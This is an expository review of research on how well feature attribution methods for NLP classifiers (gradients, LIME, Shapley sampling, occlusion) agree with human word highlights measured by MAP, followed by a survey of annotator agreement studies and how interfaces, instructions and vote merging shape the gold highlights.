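Atanasova and colleagues trained a BERT, a CNN and an LSTM on each of three datasets, repeating each training run with five different random seeds. One training set has about 549,000 sentence pairs (e-SNLI), another has 22,000 tweets, and the third has 1,399 film reviews.

They then ran six attribution methods on every model. The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each number that represents a token, and gradient times input (InputXGradient) multiplies that slope by the number itself. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but blocks negative signals at ReLUs, a common type of unit. The other three methods were Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion, which blanks out one token at a time.

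BERT represents each token by 768 numbers, so a gradient method yields 768 values per token. Atanasova and colleagues combined these values using the mean and, separately, the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Each cell below gives the MAP for BERT, the CNN and the LSTM, in that order.

| Attribution method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.614 / 0.600 / 0.502 | 0.187 / 0.114 / 0.108 | 0.725 / 0.816 / 0.710 |
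| Plain gradient, L2 | 0.615 / 0.600 / 0.502 | 0.188 / 0.115 / 0.108 | 0.726 / 0.815 / 0.710 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 / 0.435 / 0.364 | 0.118 / 0.121 / 0.098 | 0.620 / 0.736 / 0.570 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.624 / 0.580 / 0.511 | 0.193 / 0.113 / 0.110 | 0.774 / 0.774 / 0.697 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.340 / 0.269 / 0.333 | 0.109 / 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.589 / 0.501 / 0.527 |
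| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 0.615 / 0.600 / 0.502 | 0.189 / 0.114 / 0.109 | 0.726 / 0.815 / 0.711 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 / 0.487 / 0.358 | 0.091 / 0.090 / 0.086 | 0.710 / 0.760 / 0.694 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 / 0.471 / 0.396 | 0.168 / 0.119 / 0.086 | 0.716 / 0.789 / 0.605 |
| LIME | 0.465 / 0.466 / 0.429 | 0.127 / 0.125 / 0.089 | 0.745 / 0.737 / 0.638 |
| Random ranking | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

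A gradient method has the highest MAP in eight of the nine combinations of classifier and dataset. In the ninth, the CNN on film reviews, LIME leads by 0.004, which is within the variation between seeds. Gradient methods also take little compute. For BERT on e-SNLI, Shapley sampling took about 330 times as many operations as the plain gradient.

The table has fewer independent entries than rows, though. Both versions of the plain gradient and the L2 version of guided backpropagation are within 0.002 of one another everywhere. For BERT, this is because the model contains no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation has nothing to block and computes the ordinary gradient. These three high-scoring rows are therefore one method and shouldn't count as three successes for gradients.

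### The untrained-model control

Atanasova and colleagues' models with random weights show how much agreement each method reaches when the model has learned nothing about the task. The most striking results are for the LSTM on e-SNLI:

| Attribution method | Trained | Untrained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.122 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.502 | 0.411 | 0.091 |
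| LIME | 0.429 | 0.309 | 0.120 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.396 | 0.291 | 0.105 |
| Occlusion | 0.358 | 0.281 | 0.077 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.333 | 0.382 | −0.049 |

The plain gradient on an untrained LSTM has a higher MAP than Shapley sampling or occlusion on a trained one. Ranking the methods by their gain over the untrained model, instead of by raw score, moves LIME above the plain gradient. This control can change the order because each method has its own untrained score, whereas chance correction can't.

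Word position is one possible explanation for the untrained model's raised score, though this is an inference, since the study doesn't offer a cause. An LSTM processes text step by step, and in an untrained network a token's influence tends to fade with its distance from the point where the classifier reads the result. Gradients are then larger for some positions than for others. An e-SNLI input consists of two consecutive sentences, and annotators may mark more words in the one with larger gradients, which would raise the score.

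Position alone could produce an effect of this size. For example, a text might have 27 tokens, five of them highlighted, with the last ten forming the second sentence. A ranking that puts the whole second sentence ahead of the first, but is otherwise random, has an expected average precision (AP) of 0.37 if three of the five highlighted tokens are in the second sentence and 0.48 if four are. The untrained LSTM's 0.411 falls between these two values, and the chance level is 0.28. However, the LSTM in the study reads the text in both directions, so early tokens may have large gradients too, and only a direct test could confirm that position explains the effect.

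Another possible explanation is the word vectors. The CNN and the LSTM start from GloVe vectors, which were pretrained on large amounts of text. If the untrained models kept those vectors, they had some information about words before any training on the task and could respond differently to "stick" and "the". The length of the vectors is unlikely to be the main cause, because multiplying the gradient by the vector lowered the untrained LSTM's MAP from 0.41 to 0.39.

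Either effect would be clearest in methods that ignore the sign of a contribution. Removing an influential token from an untrained model's input is as likely to raise the output as to lower it, so a signed method ranks such tokens at the top and at the bottom about equally often. Occlusion and Shapley sampling are signed and stay close to the random ranking, which fits this explanation. Guided backpropagation with the mean is also signed, but its score of 0.382 doesn't fit.

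The control doesn't always raise the baseline. On tweets, the plain gradient had a MAP of 0.50 on an untrained BERT, below the 0.57 of a random ranking. On film reviews, the LSTM's plain gradient had a MAP of 0.106 before training and 0.108 after. The random ranking had 0.079, so almost all of the gradient's small lead existed before training.

### Do better classifiers agree more with people?

Atanasova and colleagues observed that the CNN and the LSTM always had lower MAP than BERT, the most accurate of the three, and took this as a sign that better-performing models tend to agree more with people. If so, MAP would be a rough check on whether a model has learned sensible reasons. The table compares each classifier's F1 score, which measures how well it predicts the labels, with its best MAP from any method.

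| Dataset | F1: BERT / CNN / LSTM | Best MAP: BERT / CNN / LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.892 / 0.768 / 0.793 | 0.624 / 0.600 / 0.511 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.856 / 0.773 / 0.567 | 0.193 / 0.125 / 0.110 |
| Tweets | 0.781 / 0.730 / 0.727 | 0.774 / 0.816 / 0.711 |

Ranking the models by predictive performance and by agreement with people gives the same order only for film reviews. On e-SNLI the LSTM predicts better than the CNN but agrees less with people. Atanasova and colleagues noted this and suggested that the LSTM's internal representations may be less in line with human reasons. On tweets the CNN beats BERT by 0.042 in MAP, several times the variation between seeds, although its F1 score is 0.05 lower. It also has the higher MAP for six of the nine method variants, with one tie. Even on e-SNLI, BERT does not always have the higher MAP, since gradient times input with mean aggregation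 gives 0.435 for the CNN and 0.356 for BERT.

The CNN's lead on tweets depends on the baseline. For the methods with the best scores, the untrained CNN scores 0.593 and the untrained BERT 0.499. If we rescale the scores so that each classifier's untrained score is 0 and the maximum is still 1, BERT and the CNN both score 0.55. The tweet results therefore don't show that worse models agree more with people, but they don't support the claimed correlation either.

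Three classifiers are too few to test it. BERT differs from the others in architecture, size and pre-training as well as accuracy, and any of these could affect the gradients. The study also always explains the correct label, so a weaker classifier has more attributions for labels it did not predict. A better test would be to stop training one architecture at different points and compare MAP only on texts that every version classifies correctly.

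### How the sign of a score changes the ranking

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, repeated the e-SNLI comparison with three BERT models and eight attribution methods. Five of the methods give several values per token:

| Attribution method | MAP with the mean | MAP with the L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.653 | 0.653 |
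| Gradient times input | 0.395 | 0.651 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.413 | 0.653 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.633 |
| Layer activation | 0.230 | 0.437 |

The other three give one signed score per token. Occlusion had a MAP of 0.547, Shapley sampling 0.522 and LIME 0.407.

Both columns use the same model and gradients and differ only in how the values are combined. This difference raises the score of gradient times input by 0.256, from the worst of these eight methods, apart from layer activation, to within 0.002 of the best. That increase is larger than the gap between the L2 version and any of the perturbation methods.

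To see how this happens, imagine a model with only two numbers per token:

| Token | Values | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9, −0.8 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| B | +0.2, +0.1 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| C | −0.6, −0.5 | −0.55 | 0.78 |

The mean ranks the tokens B, A, C. Token A has the largest values, but they nearly cancel. Token C comes last because its strongly negative score counts as evidence against the label. The L2 norm ranks the tokens A, C, B because squaring removes the signs. If an annotator had highlighted A and C, AP would be 0.58 with the mean and 1 with the L2 norm.

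Averaging attribution values lowers MAP when the values can be positive or negative. As Zaman and Belinkov point out, the plain gradient method returns absolute values, and its MAP is the same with the mean as with the L2 norm. Atanasova and colleagues had suspected that averaging itself was the problem, because averaging many values would smooth out the differences between tokens.

In the 2020 results for gradient times input and guided backpropagation, the L2 norm, which ignores the sign, has the higher MAP in 17 of 18 comparisons. It is less obvious why ignoring the sign should bring a ranking closer to human annotations. In the film review from the first section, it reduced agreement by moving "drags" up to second place. Texts with clear evidence on both sides must be too rare, or their signs too unreliable, for this effect to dominate the results.

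The signs of the attributions may be unreliable. Gradient times input extends the slope at the actual text in a straight line to a vector of zeros, but the output of a real network rarely changes in a straight line. In e-SNLI, a single word also often doesn't clearly count for or against a label. One pair says that an adult "holds a stick" and then that the adult is "empty-handed". The contradiction depends on both phrases, so it makes little sense to ask whether "stick" alone counts for or against the label "contradiction", although an annotator would naturally mark it.

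The L2 norm discards the sign of each attribution, and MAP doesn't measure this loss. A heat map made this way would show "superb" and "drags" in the same colour, so a reader couldn't tell which supported the positive label.

### Other choices that move the score

Agreement can also depend on which output the attributions explain. Zaman and Belinkov compared attributions for the score of the predicted label with attributions for the loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct label. Switching from the score to the loss barely changed agreement for the plain gradient, from 0.653 to 0.655, but lowered it from 0.547 to 0.476 for occlusion and from 0.522 to 0.460 for Shapley sampling.

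Wrong predictions can't account for drops of this size. If the models were wrong about one time in ten, roughly like the BERT in the 2020 study, those texts alone would have to lose 0.71 AP each to lower occlusion's average by 0.071, which is more than the average text's starting AP. The two outputs must therefore lead to different rankings even when the model is right. A likely reason is that the loss depends on the scores of all the labels, not just one. A word that raises all three labels' scores equally would be important for a single label's score but unimportant for the loss.

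Many models split rare words into pieces, but people highlight whole words. Suppose a model splits "superb" into two pieces with scores of 0.40 and 0.10, and the other words of the film review keep their scores. Adding the pieces gives 0.50, so "superb" stays in first place and AP is still 0.72. Averaging them gives 0.25, which puts "superb" behind "but" and lowers AP to 0.56. Treating the pieces as two highlighted tokens gives an AP of 0.71. Adding also favours words with many pieces, which tend to be rare. If annotators mark rare words more often than common ones, adding raises MAP regardless of what the model did.

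Long texts raise a similar problem because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which cuts off the end of an average film review. If the highlights are spread evenly, about 34 of the 56 highlighted tokens remain. An evaluation script might give the truncated tokens a score of zero, which puts them last under the L2 norm. Even a perfect ranking of the remaining tokens would then have an AP of only about 0.63. The same ranking would have an AP of 1 if the script removed the truncated tokens from both the text and the highlight. With signed scores, zero isn't the lowest value, so truncated tokens would rank above tokens scored as evidence against the label.

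### Gradients against perturbations

The comparisons that favour gradient methods mostly set unsigned gradient scores against signed scores from occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME, which show whether a token raised or lowered the output. When only signed scores are compared, the perturbation methods score higher. In Atanasova and colleagues' results for BERT on e-SNLI, the signed gradient methods scored 0.34 and 0.36, while occlusion, Shapley sampling and LIME scored between 0.47 and 0.54. In Zaman and Belinkov's results, the best signed gradient method, Integrated Gradients, scored 0.473, below both occlusion and Shapley sampling.

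A fair comparison would also take the absolute values of the perturbation scores before ranking. Until someone does this, gradient methods may have a high MAP on e-SNLI more because their scores are unsigned than because they use gradients.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, describe how studies contradict one another on which attribution methods agree best with humans. By their account, Attanasio and colleagues (2022), working on misogyny detection, found that perturbation methods agree better with human preferences than gradient methods do. Ding and Koehn (2021) found Integrated Gradients more plausible than the plain gradient, while Zaman and Belinkov found the reverse. These studies used different tasks, models and data, any of which could explain the conflict.

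Kamp and colleagues compared attribution methods on e-SNLI using DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Two perturbation-based methods (LIME and a version of SHAP) and the plain gradient agreed best with the human annotations. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did worse. One would expect this order from the sign effect if their plain gradient was unsigned, as it was in the other two studies.

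They suspected that the conflict comes partly from how many top-scored tokens a study counts. Instead of MAP, they used agreement@k. Each method or person selects some tokens, and each token gets the share of methods or people that selected it. Agreement@k is the average of these shares over all tokens selected at least once. If one method's top three words in the film review are "superb", "but" and "acting", and another's are "superb", "acting" and "is", two words get a share of 1 and two get 0.5, for an agreement of 0.75. Two methods with no top words in common would still get 0.5, which seems high for no overlap.

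Agreement with human annotations generally rose with k, partly because two selections must overlap once each covers most of a sentence. Perturbation methods agreed closely with the annotations at small k, whereas gradient methods needed a larger k to agree equally well. A study that uses k = 3 could therefore favour perturbation methods more than one that uses k = 10, even with identical attributions.

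Kamp and colleagues then used the scores to set k, selecting each token that scored above both of its neighbours and above the sentence's average. This rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while the annotators had marked about four. With this cut-off, the perturbation methods and the plain gradient no longer led, mainly because Integrated Gradients and gradient times input improved.

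MAP has no cutoff k, but if people mark about four tokens, a method that spreads high scores over seven or eight will still tend to have a lower MAP than one that concentrates them on four. Two methods may therefore differ in MAP because one spreads its scores more widely, even if both have found the same important region of the sentence.

### What a place in the ranking means

Within one benchmark, all methods explain the same model on the same texts. If the researchers also fix the label, the sign rule, the treatment of word pieces and the text length, differences in MAP must come from the methods. The ranking can be quite dependable, and on e-SNLI both large studies put the unsigned gradients first. But a new model or a different rule for combining values could change the ranking.

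A high rank doesn't show that a method identifies the tokens the model relied on. Layer activation, for example, scores a token by the size of the signals in one layer and ignores which label the model predicted, so it would give the same explanation for "contradiction" as for "entailment". Yet its MAP with the L2 norm is 0.437, higher than the 0.407 of LIME, which tests how the output responds to changes in the text. A method can agree with people because it tends to pick out content words, which annotators also mark. Zaman and Belinkov also tested faithfulness and found that the most faithful methods were not the ones that agreed best with people.

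The design works better for finding mistakes. If a method that normally does well scores below the random ranking, the method or the evaluation probably needs checking. Guided backpropagation with the mean did this for the CNN on tweets, scoring 0.50 against 0.57 for the random ranking. Using the L2 norm instead raised the score to 0.82, which suggests that averaging caused the low score.

### Pairs of words and larger models

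The "stick" and "empty-handed" example suggests that single tokens may be the wrong unit for some tasks. Sun and colleagues compared scores for single tokens, pairs of tokens (one from each part of the input), and pairs of longer spans. They used BERT and a related model, BART, on the sentence pairs of SNLI, from which e-SNLI takes its texts, and on FEVER, where a model checks a claim against evidence. Annotators had linked matching spans in 3,865 SNLI texts and 3,206 FEVER texts.

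A pair of spans contains more words than a single token, so comparing the top three explanations of each type would be unfair. Sun and colleagues therefore matched the types by the number of distinct tokens they covered. They calculated one MAP score for whether an explanation contained the right words and another for whether it linked the right words to each other.

For the right words, pairs and spans usually had higher MAP than single tokens. The results for single tokens are surprisingly poor:

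| Task and model | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | 0.755 | 0.776 | 0.707 | 0.763 |
| SNLI, BART | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.704 | 0.733 |
| FEVER, BERT | 0.581 | 0.569 | 0.611 | 0.631 |
| FEVER, BART | 0.594 | 0.522 | 0.576 | 0.609 |

Only two of the twelve scores beat randomly chosen tokens, and by no more than 0.013. The 0.755 here and the 0.624 in the 2020 study are on different scales, even though both papers call them MAP, because the random baseline is 0.76 here and was 0.30 there. The higher score therefore doesn't show that agreement on this kind of sentence pair has improved.

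Part of the advantage of spans also appears with random selection. On FEVER with BERT, randomly chosen span pairs had a MAP of 0.675, against 0.631 for random single tokens. Pairs and spans still did better than single tokens when each type was compared with its own random baseline. Token pairs beat random pairs in eight of twelve cases, and spans beat random spans in seven. The clearest success was for BART on SNLI, where span pairs based on Integrated Gradients had a MAP of 0.828, compared with 0.700 for random span pairs.

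The reference may favour pair and span methods, because annotators chose its words while linking parts of the two texts. Linking the right words was much harder than finding them. The best span method for BERT on SNLI had a MAP of 0.783 for the words and 0.574 for the links.

The pruning study by Tropeano and colleagues measures agreement with human highlights on larger language models, but doesn't rank attribution methods. Agreement stayed broadly stable, with modest drops, as they removed attention layers.

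Agreement stayed stable even though some of the pruned models had stopped working. With 16 layers removed, Mistral 7B's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews with two possible labels, fell from 0.858 to 0.500, which is no better than chance. If agreement with people depended closely on a model's accuracy, it should have fallen sharply too. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning mostly preserves the ranking of the words while changing how much the model relies on them.

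With only 23 annotated texts per dataset, the sample is too small to rule out moderate changes in AP after pruning. If the change in AP for individual texts had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average change over 23 texts would have a standard error of about 0.04, and a real drop of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. The study averaged over three runs of LIME, which reduces the randomness of LIME but not the sampling error from using so few texts. The similar pattern across eight datasets, with 184 texts in total, makes the overall finding more credible than the result for any one dataset. Scoring the same texts with a randomly initialised Mistral would show how much of this agreement requires a trained model.

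## Annotation studies of how far people agree on the words that matter

Mean average precision (MAP) treats the gold highlight as the right answer. If two careful people would mark different words in the same text, an attribution method's score depends on whose marks the researchers collected as well as on the method's own mistakes. When researchers have asked several people to highlight the same texts, agreement on which words to mark has usually been modest, sometimes even where nearly everyone chose the same label.

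### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose annotators A, B and C highlight a text of 10 tokens. A marks tokens 3 and 4, B marks 4, 5 and 6, and C marks only 4. Each token allows three comparisons between pairs of annotators, and in 24 of the 30 comparisons the two people made the same choice. This is weaker agreement than it sounds, because in 21 of those 24 both people left the token unmarked, which would happen often even if everyone marked tokens at random.

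Krippendorff's α, the statistic that most of these studies report, corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, here 6/30 or 0.20. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same choices were assigned to tokens at random. The three annotators made 6 "yes" and 24 "no" choices, and two choices drawn at random from these 30 differ with probability 0.331. So α is 1 − 0.20/0.331, or 0.40. An α of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

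Some studies instead report the intersection over union (IoU) of two people's highlights. A and B both marked one of the four tokens that at least one of them marked, so their IoU is 0.25. IoU does not correct for chance agreement.

### What the studies measured

The hate speech dataset HateXplain has three annotators per post. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports an α of 0.49 for its highlights and an average IoU of 0.35 between annotators. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports an α of 0.46 for the same dataset. Small differences between published values therefore shouldn't be given much weight. HateBRXplain is a Portuguese counterpart with 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Its two expert annotators reached an α of 0.62 and an IoU of 0.67. Their expertise may explain the higher values, but the labelling task was also simpler, with two labels instead of three.

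Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, designed an experiment to study highlighting. They had 332 people label the same ten film reviews as positive or negative and mark the words that supported their label. Different groups had different instructions or interfaces, and the analysis used 18 people per group. On six of the reviews, everyone in every group chose the same label, and on the other four, α for labels was at least 0.8. But α for highlights was only about 0.3. Each review had a handful of words that nearly everyone marked and many more that only some people marked. Agreement tended to be highest on short reviews and lowest on long reviews and those that mostly summarized the plot.

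*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduces the LiveNLI dataset. Annotators read two sentences and judged whether the second was true, false or undetermined given the first. They then explained their choice in writing and highlighted the words most important to the explanation.

| Dataset | Texts | People per text | α for labels | α for highlights |
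|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | about 20,000 posts | 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | about 7,000 comments | 2 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Sullivan film reviews | 10 reviews | 18 per group | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.28 to 0.35 |
| LiveNLI | 122 sentence pairs | at least 10 | not reported | 0.22 |

The film reviews in the table come from the one-sided conditions, in which people marked only the words that supported their chosen label. LiveNLI's value is low partly because most of its texts came from earlier work on sentence pairs that people label differently. Disagreement about labels doesn't fully explain the low value, since α rose only to between 0.25 and 0.31 among people who had chosen the same label or labels, and it was 0.08 on one pair with a unanimous label.

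Annotators can also agree on which words matter but disagree on the label. In HateXplain, they agreed slightly more about the words than about the label, perhaps because two people can mark the same slur and still disagree over whether the post is hateful or merely offensive. Jiang and colleagues found a clearer example in a pair of sentences. One mentions a "metaphor" devised by a manipulator, and the other states that the manipulator created "the simile". Three annotators all highlighted the same two words, "metaphor" and "simile", but chose three different labels. One considered every metaphor a simile, another considered them different things, and the third thought the manipulator might have created both.

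An attribution method that ranked those two words first would have an average precision (AP) of 1 against all three highlights. The score would be the same whether the model had treated the words as synonyms or as opposites, a difference that matters for explaining the prediction.

### Careless work and the wording of the task

Some disagreement comes from careless annotation. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) hired workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to highlight words in 100 commonsense questions and 100 film review sentences, all chosen to have an obvious correct answer. Although the workers had been told that empty highlights would be rejected, about 17% of the highlights for the questions were empty among workers with an approval rate above 80% on past tasks. With a 95% threshold, 1.7% were empty, but some workers still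 marked only the first word, or mostly words such as "the" and "is". Some workers with the site's highest qualification also did this consistently.

Chiang and Lee then picked reliable workers by hand and varied the instructions. One version told workers to mark a word only if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. This version produced the shortest highlights on both datasets, with the fewest function words, and increased agreement on some data. Workers who were shown example highlights of whole phrases marked longer highlights than those shown single words, but the examples did not increase agreement.

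They also found that some attribution methods scored better against highlights collected under particular instructions. A benchmark ranking may therefore depend partly on the wording of the annotation task. For instance, the removal instruction might favour occlusion because occlusion also works by removing words, but this is a guess.

Sullivan and colleagues found that wording had a smaller effect. They compared six sets of instructions, including two from earlier datasets, one asking for "the most important" words and phrases and the other for "ALL" of them. The typical participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the instructions, and the differences were not statistically significant. The two studies are compatible if people follow their own habits when given general phrases such as "most important", but not when given a concrete test for each word.

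People vary a lot in how many words they mark. Under one set of instructions, a quarter of participants marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

Agreement may also depend on whether annotators choose the label themselves. *ER-Test* (2022), a study of training models on highlights, measured the overlap between crowd workers' highlights after discarding low-effort responses. The overlap was 0.78 when workers only highlighted and 0.66 when they also chose the label. People who choose different labels highlight words to justify different answers, which would lower the overlap. Annotators for many datasets, including e-SNLI, see the correct label and supply only the reason, so their highlights may look more consistent than they would if the annotators chose the labels themselves.

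### Dragging, clicking and surrounding words

The interface had a larger effect than the instructions in the film review experiment. The typical participant marked 14.2% of the text when they could drag the mouse across several words at once, 5.7% when they had to click each word separately, and 4.5% when the task also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". People tended to mark "worst movie I have seen" when they could drag and "worst movie" when they had to click. When also asked for "words", they often marked only "worst".

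These differences affect MAP even if people agree on what matters in the review. The ten reviews average about 225 words. At that length, a random ranking scores about 0.16 when annotators highlight 14.2% of the words and 0.08 when they highlight 5.7%. Removing the dragging function can thus halve the random score without changing the texts or the model.

The table below shows the effect on a single text, the film review from the first section, "The plot drags but the acting is superb". The attribution scores are the same in every row.

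| What the annotator marks | AP | Chance level | Chance-corrected AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| acting is superb | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| the acting is superb | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

If asked, all three annotators would presumably give the same reason, that the reviewer admired the acting. The scores still differ after the chance correction because the attribution method loses points for ranking "is" and "the" low, which is arguably where they belong.

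Jiang and colleagues suspected a similar problem in LiveNLI, whose interface allowed dragging. Many highlights covered entire clauses, and on average people's written explanations mentioned only 57% of the words they had highlighted. They cite Sullivan and colleagues as finding that agreement rises without dragging, but the published figures are less clear. Without dragging, α was 0.29 when the task asked for "words and phrases", no better than with dragging. It reached 0.38 only when the task asked for "words". Asking for "words" seems to have made people more consistent, and removing dragging mainly shortened their highlights.

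### Different reasons for the same label

People also highlight different words because they reason differently. *LITEX* (2025) classifies the written explanations in e-SNLI by type of reasoning, such as appeals to word meaning, sentence structure or general knowledge. Of 1,002 sentence pairs with three explanations each, 613 had explanations of more than one type, although all three supported the same label. Explanations based on sentence structure have the longest highlights, while those based on general knowledge have short ones. The share of words highlighted in e-SNLI therefore depends partly on which reason the annotator thought of.

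In a smaller experiment in the same paper, two annotators received 201 items, each with the correct label and a written explanation, and highlighted the words that supported the explanation. Their highlights had an IoU of 0.889, far above the 0.35 for HateXplain. This suggests that people mark much the same words once they know which reason they are marking. However, the experiment had no comparison group without explanations, so similar training or habits may also have contributed to the agreement.

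The same two annotators' highlights had IoUs of only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original e-SNLI highlights. The original highlights came from the people who wrote the explanations, so different reasons can't explain the gap. But those people worked on another project with its own instructions, and the two groups could easily have followed different conventions about how much to mark. A method that reproduced the new annotators' choices would therefore still lose points when scored against the widely used original highlights.

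### Merging several annotators

Most evaluations reduce the annotators' marks to one gold highlight before computing AP. A majority highlight keeps the tokens that more than half of the annotators marked, and a union highlight keeps every token that anyone marked. Evaluations can also score the attributions against each annotator separately and average the results.

Suppose an attribution method ranks the tokens of the 10-token text in the order 5, 4, 3, 9, 6, followed by the rest. It ranks token 4, the only token that a majority of annotators highlighted, second. The union consists of tokens 3, 4, 5 and 6, which the method ranks third, second, first and fifth. The AP is 0.58 against A's highlight, 0.87 against B's and 0.50 against C's.

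| Reference | AP | Chance level | Chance-corrected AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority highlight | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Union highlight | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Average over annotators | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The same ranking looks mediocre or nearly perfect depending on how the researchers merged the annotations. The difference comes mainly from token 5, which the method ranks first and only B marked. A majority vote counts it as an error, and the union counts it as a success. Chance correction widens the range because highlight length is not the main cause of the difference.

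A majority highlight gets shorter as annotators disagree more. If no token has enough votes, the highlight is empty and AP is undefined. A union highlight grows with the number of annotators. The film review experiment had many words that only a few people marked, so the union over 18 people would be much longer than a typical person's highlight. MAP values from a dataset with three annotators and one with ten are therefore hard to compare if both use the union.

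With two annotators, as in HateBRXplain, a majority vote needs a rule for ties. *Disagreeing Rationales* converts averaged marks into a yes-or-no highlight with a threshold of 0.5. A token that only one of two experts marked averages exactly 0.5, so "at least 0.5" keeps every token that either expert marked, while "more than 0.5" keeps only those that both marked.

A majority vote can also remove a dissenting annotator's reasons. Two annotators labelled one HateXplain post about immigration "hate speech", and the third labelled it "offensive". Only the third marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", so the majority highlight drops all three words and is identical to the highlight of one of the other annotators. "Idiot" is an insult, and may well be why someone would call the post offensive.

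### Graded highlights

A soft highlight avoids the vote by giving each token the share of annotators who marked it. In the 10-token text, token 4 has a value of 1, tokens 3, 5 and 6 have a value of 1/3, and the rest have 0. This preserves more information, but AP needs yes-or-no labels, so it can't directly use a value like 1/3.

AP can be extended by counting token 5 as a third of a highlighted token. Precision at each rank becomes the sum of the values so far divided by the rank, and AP weights each precision by the value of the token at that rank. The attribution method's ranking then scores 0.55. However, even the ideal ranking, with token 4 first and tokens 3, 5 and 6 next, scores only 0.79, because precision falls as soon as a token with a value below 1 appears. Dividing by the ideal score gives 0.70, but this new measure isn't comparable with published MAP values.

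*Disagreeing Rationales* computes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) against soft highlights, which it describes as a continuous relevance signal. It gives no formula, so it is unclear how its values relate to ordinary AP. Other studies avoid the problem by converting soft highlights to binary ones. A compromise that stays within the definition of AP is to compute it at every possible vote threshold and report all the values, which shows how much the score depends on disagreement. Here, AP is 0.95 at the lowest threshold (the union) and 0.50 when two or three votes are required.

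### How well could a person score?

Since people disagree this much, it would help to know what AP a person would reach. The simplest idea is to treat one annotator's highlight as if it were a set of attribution scores and compute AP against another's. A's highlight gives tokens 3 and 4 a score of 1 and the other eight a score of 0. One of A's two tokens is in B's highlight, so precision is 1/2 at a recall of 1/3. The remaining tokens are all tied and enter together, with precision 3/10, so

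AP = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 3/10) = 0.37

A's score is below the chance level of 0.45 for B's highlight, even though A did better than chance, since half of A's tokens are in B's highlight and only three tenths of all tokens are. The score is low because A did not rank the eight unmarked tokens, and the usual rule for ties gives all of them the precision at the end of the list. Averaging over all possible orders of the tied tokens raises A's score to 0.53, which is correctly above chance.

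It isn't fair to compare A with an attribution method that ranks every token. A's ranking is random after the first few choices, while the method can still raise its score by ordering the remaining tokens well. The method could therefore beat this "human" score without agreeing with B any more than A does about the most important words.

A fairer estimate ranks the tokens by the votes of all the other annotators. We hold out one annotator, rank the tokens by how many of the others marked them, and compute AP against the held-out highlight, averaging over the possible orders of tied tokens. Repeating this for each annotator in the example gives 0.66 for A, 0.62 for B and 1.00 for C, for a mean of 0.76. The attribution method's mean against the same three highlights was 0.65, and the chance level was 0.37. The method's score is therefore about 70% of the way from chance to the mean for the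 other annotators' rankings.

Three annotators are barely enough for this estimate, because two people's votes leave most tokens tied. The 10 or more annotators in LiveNLI or the 18 per group in the film review experiment would give a much better ranking. The result also isn't a strict upper limit. For the three highlights in the example, the best possible single ranking begins 4, 3, 5, 6 and has a mean AP of only 0.94, because perfect scores for A and B would require different tokens in second place.

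We can also ignore the full ranking and compare sets of equal size. A marked two tokens, so we take the method's top two, tokens 5 and 4. Their F1 against B's highlight is 0.80, compared with 0.40 for A's two tokens, so on this text the method agrees with B more than A does.

People may also disagree with their own earlier annotations. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) tests this by having three annotators highlight the evidence for factual claims over several weeks and repeating the first three samples in the last batch. Three samples are too few for a precise estimate, but the design is worth repeating on a larger scale. If people change their own highlights as much as they differ from one another, their disagreement is mostly noise.

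### Annotators' backgrounds and demographic gaps

Mihaila, citing a 2024 survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues, reports that annotators highlight different tokens, particularly across demographic groups. If most of a dataset's annotators come from one group, a high MAP may reflect agreement with that group's reasons.

*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) provides annotations for 480 texts from DynaSent and 263 from SST-2, two sentiment datasets. One person from each of six demographic groups annotated each text, choosing their own label and marking the words that supported it. Researchers can therefore score the same attributions against each group's highlights. Because each group has only one annotation per text, a difference on a single text could reflect the two individuals rather than their groups, so only averages over many texts can show a group difference.

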